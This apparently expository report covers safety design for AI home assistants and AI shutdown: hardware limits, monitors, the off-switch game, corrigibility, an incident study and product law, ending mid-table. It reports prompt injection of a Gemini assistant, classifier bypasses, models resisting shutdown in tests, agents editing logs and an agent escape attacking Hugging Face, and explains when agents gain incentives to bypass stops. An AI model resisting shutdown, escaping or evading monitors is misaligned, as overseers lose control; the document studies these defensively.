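*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens with someone asking a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". Suppose an assistant interprets this as 60°C, which can cause a serious scald within seconds. An electric heater warms the water as it flows to the bath, and the designer has fixed the maximum temperature at 43°C. These settings are invented, but the sequence of checks is realistic.

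| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission | Passes, because the resident is allowed to run a bath |
| Limit in the hub's software | Should refuse, but a faulty update has removed it |
| Fixed limit in the heater | Refuses 60°C, keeps the previous setting of 38°C and returns an error |
| Mechanical mixing valve before the tap | Has nothing to correct, but would add cold water if the heater's electronics failed |

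If a heater rejects a setting as too high, the assistant should tell the user and ask for a lower one. It should not keep trying other commands until one works.

Refusing the request makes the mistake visible. If the heater had instead lowered the request to 43°C without comment, it would have prevented the scald but hidden the error. If the model meant 104°F, a comfortable 40°C, but sent "104" to a heater that uses Celsius, the bath would come out three degrees too hot and nobody would know why.

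The fixed limit protects against repeated mistakes as well as single ones. If a bath holds 100 litres at 38°C and the heater adds 50 litres at 60°C, the mixture reaches about 45°C. With the heater limited to 43°C, the same 50 litres would bring the bath to less than 40°C, and no number of further commands could take it above 43°C. This protection doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot with 99% accuracy would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. A limit at the heater makes mistakes about temperature much less dangerous.

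Many homes store hot water at about 60°C to kill bacteria, so a 43°C limit on the tank could make people ill. In those homes, the designer should put the limit at the mixing valve, after the tank. The limit also can't take account of who is in the bath, so water at 42°C passes every check in the table even though it is too hot for a baby.

### Confirmation, and Google's response to a 2025 study

Some actions, such as opening a window while the house is empty, are acceptable only if the user really wants them, so the system can ask for confirmation first. Fixed software should generate the question from the command itself, because a model that has been misled could describe one action and send another. A question that names the action, such as "Open the bedroom window now?", is more useful than "Continue?"

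Confirmation became one of Google's main defences after *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that hostile text could make a Gemini-powered assistant operate a home's windows, lights and boiler. The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google asked them for 90 days to respond before they published.

In a statement included in the paper, Google lists three main changes. Gemini now asks for explicit approval before many sensitive operations, including device control. It removes suspicious links more reliably, and a classifier filters out malicious instructions. Google says it tested the changes by repeating the original attacks and many variations, but the statement includes no success rates.

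Nassi and colleagues also revised their risk ratings, which combine the harm an attack could do with its likelihood. They estimate likelihood by averaging scores from 0 to 3 on six factors, including the attacker's equipment, expertise and preparation time. With defences in place, the scores were 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. The average, 1.17, falls in the "unlikely" category, which ends at 1.2.

The revised ratings are very sensitive to the researchers' judgement, because one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and increase each of these risks by one level. The last column shows the ratings that the researchers' matrix gives in that case.

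| Attack | Original risk | Revised risk | Risk with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium | High |
| Turning on the boiler | High | Low | Medium |
| Turning lights on or off | High | Low | Medium |

The revision assumes a set of defences that the researchers propose, such as isolating the assistant's tools from one another and comparing its planned actions with and without outside content. Google's list of defences only partly overlaps with theirs, and the revision is not a new test of Gemini. The lower ratings are a reasonable estimate of what good defences could achieve, but they don't show how often an attack on Gemini would succeed today.

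Nassi and colleagues rate the possible harm from the boiler as moderate. That rating seems reasonable for a boiler whose own thermostat and thermal cut-out work, but too low for one whose cut-out has failed.

### An independent monitor with a simple fallback

Limits and confirmations apply to one command at a time. An independent monitor, a simple, separately built checker that can overrule a complex controller, also watches what happens afterwards. For a home's heating, it might have three states:

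| State | What controls the heating | When the monitor leaves this state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The AI system | It goes to fallback if the AI stops responding or the room leaves the range of 15°C to 25°C |
| Fallback | A basic thermostat set to 18°C | It returns to normal when a person has checked the fault |
| Off, with an alarm | Nothing | It goes to fallback when a person resets it |

The monitor switches to "off" from either of the other states if the room rises above 30°C or a carbon monoxide alarm sounds. It needs its own temperature sensor, since a fault in a shared one could make both the AI and its monitor fail.

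The main advantage of such a monitor is that engineers can test it completely, whereas nobody could test every sentence that a language model might receive. With three states and six yes-or-no inputs, the monitor has only 192 combinations to test.

A commercial system from the chip maker NVIDIA uses a similar structure for industrial robots. Cameras around a warehouse feed an AI system that tracks people and vehicles. Another program checks for problems that make the images unreliable, such as steam on a lens or a failed light. A simple state machine, which is a program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, makes the final decision. It runs on an isolated part of the chip with its own power and clock. If the images become unreliable, the state machine switches the robot back to its onboard safety sensors.

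However, NVIDIA's system can also switch protection off. In its main example, a forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors register the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the state machine temporarily disables the safety system so that the forklift can work faster. If the AI then fails to detect a worker, the forklift may not stop. The heating monitor, by contrast, can take control away from the AI, but the AI can't use it to disable a cut-out.

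### Standards for AI inside and beside a safety function

This difference is central to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It discusses AI that forms part of a safety function, as in NVIDIA's forklift example, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a fixed limit on a water heater. It also covers AI that engineers use to develop safety functions.

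An AI system that is part of a safety function has to be reliable enough for the whole chain to meet its safety target. If the AI only operates alongside the safety function, engineers mainly have to show that it can't disable or interfere with the protection. This is usually much easier, especially if the protection is a mechanical valve with no data connection.

TR 5469 gives guidance, not requirements, so a product can't pass or fail it as it can IEC 61508. A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. NVIDIA, which helps lead work on the specification, described it as "upcoming" when launching its robot safety system. In the meantime, companies are using TR 5469. Agility Robotics is having NVIDIA's inspection laboratory assess its humanoid robot Digit against TR 5469, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, before another organisation decides on certification.

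The gap matters less for a household assistant if the designer keeps the AI outside the safety function, since the heater's limit then falls under ordinary appliance standards. It is more serious for a robot that relies on AI to recognise a child, because no simple limit can replace that judgement.

### What to do when a checker fails

A checker can crash, lose its connection or take too long to answer. The system must then either carry out the command unchecked or refuse it. Refusing is usually the better default for actions that could cause harm.

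*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a design for robots in which the user first approves a digitally signed description of the task, including the permitted actions, objects, places and times. The language model can propose how to do the task but can't add to these permissions. One gate compares each proposed action with the signed task, and a separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept, so a gate that gives no answer blocks the action.

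In a preliminary evaluation, two language models received hostile instructions in 240 trials. They followed the instructions in 109 trials (45%), and the permission gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is a good result for fixed rules, especially since the two models failed in quite different ways. But the gate can only enforce the task that the user signed. If someone approves a bath at 60°C, the permission gate will accept it, and the physical safety gate or the heater has to stop it.

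If the robot refuses every checked action while either of two gates is down, and each gate is down 0.1% of the time with no overlap, it will refuse those actions for about 17 hours a year. A household may accept such refusals for opening windows or starting the oven, but not for stopping a robot arm that is pressing on someone's hand.

Designers need to exempt a few actions from the safety checks. Stopping motion, turning off a heater and closing a gas valve should work even when every checker has failed, because blocking them lets the danger continue. These commands also need a route that avoids the failed software, such as a button wired directly to the device. Starting again should require all the usual checks, since refusing to start something normally leaves the house as it was.

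The list of exempt actions has to be short and specific to each device, since "off" is not the safe state for a home ventilator or a balancing robot. Exempt actions are also easier to misuse. Chepuri and Srivastava note that an attacker could use false warnings to keep a robot stopped. For most household robots, this would be a nuisance and a much smaller risk than a stop command that doesn't work.

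### Can AI planners recognise household hazards?

A language model that recognised hazards reliably would send fewer dangerous commands, and researchers have built several tests of this ability. Chepuri and Srivastava describe SafeAgentBench as giving AI planners tasks in interactive environments, mixing ordinary work with explicit hazards. RoboJailBench pairs harmless goals with hostile ones. Both measure how much useful work the planner completes as well as how safely it behaves, because a planner could be safe simply by refusing every task.

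A third test, EmbodiedGovBench, also covers whether people can override the AI and whether it recovers properly after a failure. These checks are closer to what a household needs, because a planner may recognise a hazard only after starting the task.

A planner's good score, like a fire classifier's, applies only to hazards and rooms like those in the test. The planner could do well on obvious dangers, such as metal in a microwave, and still miss a towel on a hob because its camera faces the other way.

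### A second AI or a fixed rule

Huang and colleagues list oversight by several language models as one of the defences for robots. A second model reviews the first one's commands and can block them or refer them to the user. Its advantage over a fixed rule is that it can take context into account. With a camera image of the kitchen, it might detect a towel on the hob, which a temperature limit could not.

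The two models may make the same mistakes, however. Suppose the first model sends 100 dangerous commands across many homes, and the second normally misses 10% of such commands. If their errors were independent, about 10 would get through. But if 40 of the 100 come from an error both models make, the second misses all 40 plus about 6 of the other 60, so about 46 get through, more than four times as many. Models with similar training data are likely to share some errors, and hostile text that misleads one may also mislead the other.

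Designers can reduce this problem by giving the second model only the proposed command and the sensor readings, without the text that led to the command. Using a model from another developer may also help, but probably less than a different kind of check. A fixed limit of 43°C, for example, would block every command for a higher temperature, no matter what caused it.

False warnings are the other difficulty. A household might make 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, of which 7 are dangerous. A second model that flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones would produce about 371 warnings a year, only about 6 of them for dangerous requests. If each warning asks for confirmation, the family will see about one a day and will probably learn to approve them without reading, as people learn to ignore unreliable alarms. If the assistant refuses flagged requests instead, it will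 reject about one harmless request a day. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid this, and Google's November update was partly meant to reduce unhelpful refusals.

Fixed rules can also lead to too many confirmation requests, if a company requires one for every command. They work best for hazards that a designer can define in advance with a number or a simple condition, such as hot water, a closing door or a gas valve. For these hazards, the fixed rule should take precedence. A second AI is more useful for hazards that depend on the situation. It should be able to add a refusal or a question, but never lift a fixed limit. If it misses the towel, the household is no worse off than without it, provided that nobody has stopped checking the hob because they rely on it.

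## Why an emergency stop is harder to build for general-purpose AI

A water heater's thermal cut-out can limit the damage if a language model sets the heat too high, but it doesn't stop the model. The same model may be writing software and placing orders for millions of other people, and someone may need to stop it for a danger unrelated to heaters. The cut-out is dependable because of conditions that mostly don't hold for a widely used model.

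### A water heater and a widely used model

Suppose the heater's cut-out is a bimetal switch that opens at 85°C.

| Condition | Water heater | Widely used model | What partly survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed hazard | Overheating water | People use it for tasks the developer never considered | A list of a few severe hazards |
| A measurable trigger | 85°C at the switch | No single reading indicates harm | Limits on spending, messages or room temperature |
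| A known safe state | Heating element off | Depends on every task in progress | A planned end state for each type of task |
| One place to cut power | The wire to the element | Computers that belong to several companies | The last switch before each device |
| A testable failure rate | Heat a sample of cut-outs and count the failures | Results apply only to situations like those tested | Tests of stop controls outside the model |
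| No response to the prospect of a stop | Hot water can't plan | A system that plans may take the stop into account | Controls the system can't reach |

Developers can't list every hazard of a general-purpose model, but they can guard against a few severe ones. According to Perez, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Such classifiers cover only listed subjects, and people may get past them. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to the model, citing a way to bypass the classifiers.

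It is hard to define what should trigger a stop, because harm may build up gradually. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of small steps, none of which would justify a stop. In one study Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. This is encouraging, but the detection rate alone doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. An agent may also be able to edit the logs people would need to decide whether to stop it. A fixed limit, such as €200 of spending a day, is easier to measure and can be set where the agent can't change it, but it covers only one kind of harm.

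A heater is safe when it is off, but an agent that stops halfway through a job may have paid for an order without giving an address. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a set order. An agent could similarly cancel its scheduled tasks, return the heating to the local thermostat, and then stop. This works for tasks the designer has planned for.

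If engineers heat 300 thermal cut-outs and all of them open at 85°C, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that type would fail the test. If a model stops every time it is told to in 300 tests, the result is much less informative, because a model's errors are systematic. But engineers can measure how often they can close an agent's accounts within ten seconds, which doesn't depend on what the model writes.

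The last condition is the most unusual in safety engineering. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the seven models tested complied in every scenario. However, Perez points out that a model only produces output. A separate program holds the passwords and carries out the model's requests, and people can stop that program by conventional means. This protection works only while the program has no permission to change the controls meant to stop it.

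### Stopping an action, an agent, a model or a data centre

"Turn off the AI" can mean several things. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want AI kill switches haven't made clear what the switches would shut off.

| What someone stops | How | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The device or program rejects the command | The agent may try another way to do the same thing |
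| One agent | Its operator ends the program and cancels its passwords | Scheduled jobs, sent messages and devices that are already on |
| One model | Its provider stops answering requests | Commands already sent, copies elsewhere, and agents that switch to another model |
| One data centre | Its operator cuts the power or network connection | Copies in other data centres, and household devices in their last state |

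For an overheating oven, the best choice is usually the option in the first row, together with the oven's own cut-out. Stopping the whole model would be slower, would affect people who have no problem, and might leave the oven on. But if the same model is giving dangerous commands in thousands of homes, stopping one agent at a time is too slow.

Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside them, and the power supply. A different company may control each one. A company that offers a home assistant may run its program on one firm's servers and use a model that runs on another's. If the company cuts the program's access to one service, the program may retry through a different one. Cutting the power can also destroy records that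 investigators would need.

A stop that affects more people also needs tighter control over who can use it. ISO's single-action rule makes sense for a button beside a robot arm, but for a model it would let anyone cut off millions of people from it. Even a single agent is dangerous if it obeys everyone. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Checking a person's identity prevents this but takes time, so dangerous devices still need their own stop buttons.

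### The off-switch game

Whether a planning system has a reason to leave its off switch alone depends on its goal and its assumptions about the person at the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a mathematical model of one person and one robot. The robot's program has incomplete information about what the person wants, so it estimates the average benefit to the person of each option and picks the option with the highest.

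The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

Suppose the plan is to clear out a cupboard. There is a 0.9 probability that this is worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.1 probability that it is worth −20, because the robot would throw away something important. If the robot acts immediately, the average value is:

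0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it defers to an owner who never makes a mistake, the owner allows the good plan and blocks the bad one:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is better by 2 points, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working. Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

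Deferring gives a better average than acting only when 9 − 11e is greater than 7, so e must be below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the robot's program does better on average by bypassing the switch.

Good plans that the owner blocks account for 9 of the 11 points lost. If the owner stops every bad plan but also blocks a quarter of the good ones, deferring is worth 6.75, less than the 7 from acting immediately, so the robot would bypass the switch. If the owner approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 7, the same as acting immediately. In this example, an overcautious owner weakens the robot's incentive to defer more than a careless one does.

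The robot's confidence in its plan also matters. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 but changes the chance that the plan is bad.

| Chance the plan is bad | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |

In the last row, acting is worse than doing nothing, so if the owner's error rate were above 33%, the robot would switch itself off. When the robot is almost sure its plan is good, it defers only to an owner who almost never makes mistakes. If it is completely sure, any chance of the owner making a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that with a person who always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it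 is strictly better if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

The researchers think bypassing the switch is sometimes acceptable. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch in a self-driving car that takes the child to preschool alone. But the same reasoning would let a robot that underestimates an adult's judgement ignore the adult's attempt to switch it off. An ordinary emergency stop has to work even when the person pressing it is mistaken.

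Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because that makes it less useful. The game also covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that with other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors. This makes the model more realistic about people, but the robot's decision still depends on how often they are wrong.

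### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns from experience may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise their results.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering laundry through the kitchen and 7 for taking a longer route. Half the time, someone in the kitchen stops it and sends it back, and it earns only 2. If the robot averages the points from all its trips through the kitchen, including the interrupted ones, that route is worth 6. It therefore learns to take the longer route and avoid the person who stops it, even though it has no plan to escape control.

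Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. Off-policy learning methods can achieve this because they estimate the value of the best action separately from what the robot was made to do. A robot using such a method would still value the kitchen route at 10. The proof requires limits on how often people interrupt, since a robot stopped every time would never find out where the route leads. Perez notes that with other methods, a robot may learn to avoid interruptions or even to seek them.

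Safe interruptibility solves a narrower problem than the off-switch game. It removes a bias from learning, but it doesn't prevent a robot that already understands the button from planning around it. It also has the robot ignore past stops in later decisions, whereas the off-switch game treats a stop as evidence that the plan was bad. If the owner keeps stopping the robot because a baby plays on the kitchen floor, the robot should probably learn to stay away.

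### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues introduced a broader goal called corrigibility in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

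One approach, which researchers call utility indifference, is to give the agent as many points for shutting down as it would get for carrying on. Suppose its program assigns 7 points to finishing the housework and 0 to shutting down. The agent would lose 7 points if someone pressed the stop button, so it has an incentive to prevent that. If the designers make shutdown worth 20 points, it has an incentive to press the button itself. If they make shutdown worth exactly 7, it has neither incentive.

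The balance is hard to get right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the agent receives whatever it would have expected to earn from the moment it reached the button. If the path past the button is worth 7 and a path around it is worth 10, the agent still takes the path around, because the compensation is only 7. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any agents it creates will obey the button. *Human Control* (2023) therefore counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed one of the requirements they had set, and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

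Another approach is to give the agent rules instead of balancing its rewards. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes an agent that would prefer that nobody press the button, but would have duties not to interfere and to comply. The paper acknowledges that such an agent would have a reason to look for loopholes, so the designers would have to define the duties precisely and train the agent to follow them.

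A large penalty for ignoring a stop doesn't guarantee obedience, because a valuable enough task can outweigh it. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 is enough. According to Perez, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that no ordinary numerical scale can make disobedience unacceptable whatever the reward. The stop has to rank above every other goal, however valuable. This also requires surroundings that can cope with an immediate stop, which may not be the case for a balancing robot or a home ventilator.

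In 2024, Thornley framed the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that these aims conflict, assuming that the agent ranks outcomes consistently, plans ahead, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The proof also assumes that the agent gives no weight to whether it tampered with the button, only to what happens next.

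Suppose such an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it. The agent can reduce this to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90%.

| Agent's choice | Chance of shutdown | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a press | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7 |
| Cause a press | 90% | 4.6 |

An agent that values staying on more than being shut down will prevent people from pressing the stop button, and one that values shutdown more will cause the button to be pressed. Only an agent that values the two exactly equally has no reason to interfere, and utility indifference is meant to create that balance.

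Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would choose the best way to spend five minutes and the best way to spend an hour, but wouldn't prefer the hour to the five minutes, so it would gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Thorstad reports that in simple computer games, the agents collected coins almost as efficiently as possible for each length of game and chose between short and long games nearly at random.

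Thorstad objects that this approach reduces performance too much. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent can collect 100, but one that chooses between them at random averages about 50. That loss is acceptable when the agent could do better only by delaying a shutdown its owner wants. It is harder to accept if a household robot becomes as likely to let its battery run out as to return to its charger.

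Thorstad also questions whether the original problem is as serious as its supporters believe. A dog that would like to eat something unpleasant may still drop it when asked. Similarly, an agent may highly value continuing until someone asks it to stop, and then value stopping more. The request is evidence of danger, and the agent may also value obedience for its own sake. In that case, it matters to the agent whether it tampered with the button, so Thornley's proof doesn't apply.

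This is a good reply to the claim that every capable agent must resist shutdown, but it doesn't establish that developers can train an agent to respond to requests in this way every time. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, while a household needs protection from much smaller failures. An agent that ignored one stop request in a hundred might pose no threat to humanity, but it couldn't be relied on to turn off an oven in an emergency. None of these approaches yet guarantees that an agent as complex as a language model will stop when asked, so Perez seems right that a stop should rely on controls the agent can't alter.

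### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to examine how often people manage to stop harmful AI in practice. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules and had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez then settled the models' disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally reviewed some difficult cases. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

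| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80% |
| A private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | 6% |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 | 5% |
| A court | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 3% |
| A technical cut-off during the incident | 32 | 3% |

Automatic cut-offs, the main protection in a water heater, were the least common way of stopping AI. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the AI wasn't stopped, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible in principle but didn't exist. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system, and 126 lacked the technology.

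The balance was reversed for physical harm, with technology missing in 51 of the 64 incidents in which a possible stop didn't exist, and for agents it was missing in 30 of 35. Only nine of the 51 physical cases involved robots, while 18 involved chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice. One of the robots was a security machine that hit a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and continued its patrol once the path was clear. For household robots, these results suggest that better sensors and cut-offs may matter more than new legal powers, but there were few cases.

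Only two incidents in the collection involved resistance to a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence that a system planned to avoid being switched off.

The database records things that went wrong, so a cut-off that worked quietly would probably never appear in it. The 80% figure therefore isn't a probability of failure on demand. Perez also didn't count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as a stop, so the mall incident counts as having no stop even though the mall removed its security robots within days.

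The classifications are uncertain too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. The large number of missing legal powers depends partly on a rule that counted the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as a legal problem. The general finding that technical cut-offs rarely stopped reported AI harms seems fairly secure, but the split between legal and technical causes is much less certain.

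### Is it enough to cut access or power?

Every AI system needs electricity and computers, and for a single agent in a home, cutting them off is often enough to overcome the difficulties above. The owner can also cancel the agent's access to the oven and front door, whatever the model outputs. The owner needs a control that the agent can't change and appliances that are safe without the agent, but doesn't need to solve the shutdown problem.

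Someone other than its operator can sometimes cut off an AI agent. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment with reduced safeguards, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and was able to stop it without knowing where it came from, because it controlled access to its own computers. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days later, which shows that an operator may not know there is anything to stop.

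An agent is much harder to stop completely when it runs as many copies. Suppose it has 100 copies on different servers, and an operator has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 37%. One remaining copy may be able to start others. A common control, such as an account that every copy needs, would make the copies easier to stop, but if that control failed, it would stop none of them.

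With open-weight models, the developer has no such control. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own equipment. The developer can stop offering the file, but can't recall existing copies, and cutting the power to its data centre wouldn't affect them. A copy still needs access to a household's devices to operate them, so local permissions and cut-outs remain useful. They don't prevent harm elsewhere, such as fraud or an attack on a poorly protected company.

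A stop can also hurt the people who depend on the model. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that shutting down AI services could disrupt organisations around the world, and advises them to prepare. Suppose a model controls the heating in a million homes and 2% have no working backup thermostat. Stopping the model on a freezing night would leave 20,000 homes without heating. Given that risk, whoever has the power to stop it might reasonably wait for stronger evidence of danger, and the delay could worsen the harm the stop was meant to limit.

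Perez proposes several ways to reduce this conflict. Equipment that an agent controls should have a marked manual stop that anyone can use. Hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to assess patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Some actions, such as bank transfers, should take effect only after a delay, so that a person can still cancel them after the agent has stopped. Perez allows exceptions where a delay would be dangerous.

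There is a strong case for cutting access or power when one operator controls the system and its users have a backup. The case is weak when there are copies of the model that nobody can locate, and a shutdown harms people who rely on the model for heat or medical care. If a local thermostat can keep the pipes from freezing without the model, the people who can shut the model down have less reason to hesitate.

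## What laws and company rules require for stopping products and AI models

Someone may be able to stop a product or an AI model even though no law requires them to maintain that ability or allows an official to order them to use it. Product law deals with dangerous machines through design rules before sale and recalls afterwards. AI laws are newer, and few contain an enforceable duty to stop a model.

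### Emergency stops under product law

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. A two-legged robot that collapses when it loses power would have trouble meeting that last condition. Manufacturers may leave the emergency stop off hand-held machines, and off machines where it wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't stop them any sooner.

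The regulation adds rules for autonomous mobile machines, which travel and work without an operator's constant attention. A remote supervisor's controls may only start such a machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must also be able to see the machine and its surroundings, at least through a camera.

The Machinery Regulation exempts most household appliances, including ovens, washing machines and robot vacuum cleaners, because EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover them instead. It covers powered garage doors and robot lawnmowers. Electrically operated furniture is not exempt either, so the regulation should cover a motorised bed base like Eight Sleep's. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance. If regulators class it as one, a robot strong enough to crush a hand could be exempt from an emergency-stop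 rule that applies to a lawnmower. It would still have to meet the safety requirements of the other laws.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, fills gaps that more specific laws leave. It requires consumer products to be safe, and manufacturers must consider functions that learn or change after the sale. It doesn't require a stop button. If a product turns out to be dangerous, the company must withdraw or recall it, and national authorities can order this if the company doesn't act.

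The US has no general emergency-stop rule for household products, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has rules for particular ones, such as garage-door openers. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours. After a hearing, CPSC can order the company to stop sales and to repair, replace or refund the product, but it negotiates most recalls.

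A recall is much slower than an emergency stop and, as with Nest's smoke alarms, depends on owners taking action or on a working internet connection. Recall powers also apply less clearly to a language model on remote servers, which can change an appliance's behaviour without being part of it.

### Article 14 and the ordinary home assistant

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to build this in. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use the button.

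An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of its use. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure, but not controlling the heating in a home.

A system can also be high-risk because it protects people from a dangerous product, or could endanger them if it failed. This applies only if the product falls under certain EU laws and needs an outside safety assessment. According to a UK government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance isn't high-risk on these grounds. The memorandum concerns machinery, but the Act applies the same test to other products.

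Article 14 therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary home assistant, even one that can turn on a heater. It probably would cover an AI system that replaced the flame-failure device in a gas boiler, since gas appliances are on the Act's list and need an outside assessment. The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but this duty doesn't apply to people who use AI privately at home.

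In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for Annex III systems. *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the date for AI built into regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
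| 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its emergency-stop rules |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including Article 14 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

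The last row exists because the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises this change because workers can die if an AI system that protects them fails. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation and provide a consistent level of protection. The new requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14. Whether protection becomes weaker will depend on how the Commission writes these requirements.

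The language model behind a home assistant comes under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission can require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers the model's availability on the market and doesn't give anyone in the house a way to stop it.

### What forty AI laws and policies require

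Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

| Law | What can be stopped | Who acts | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
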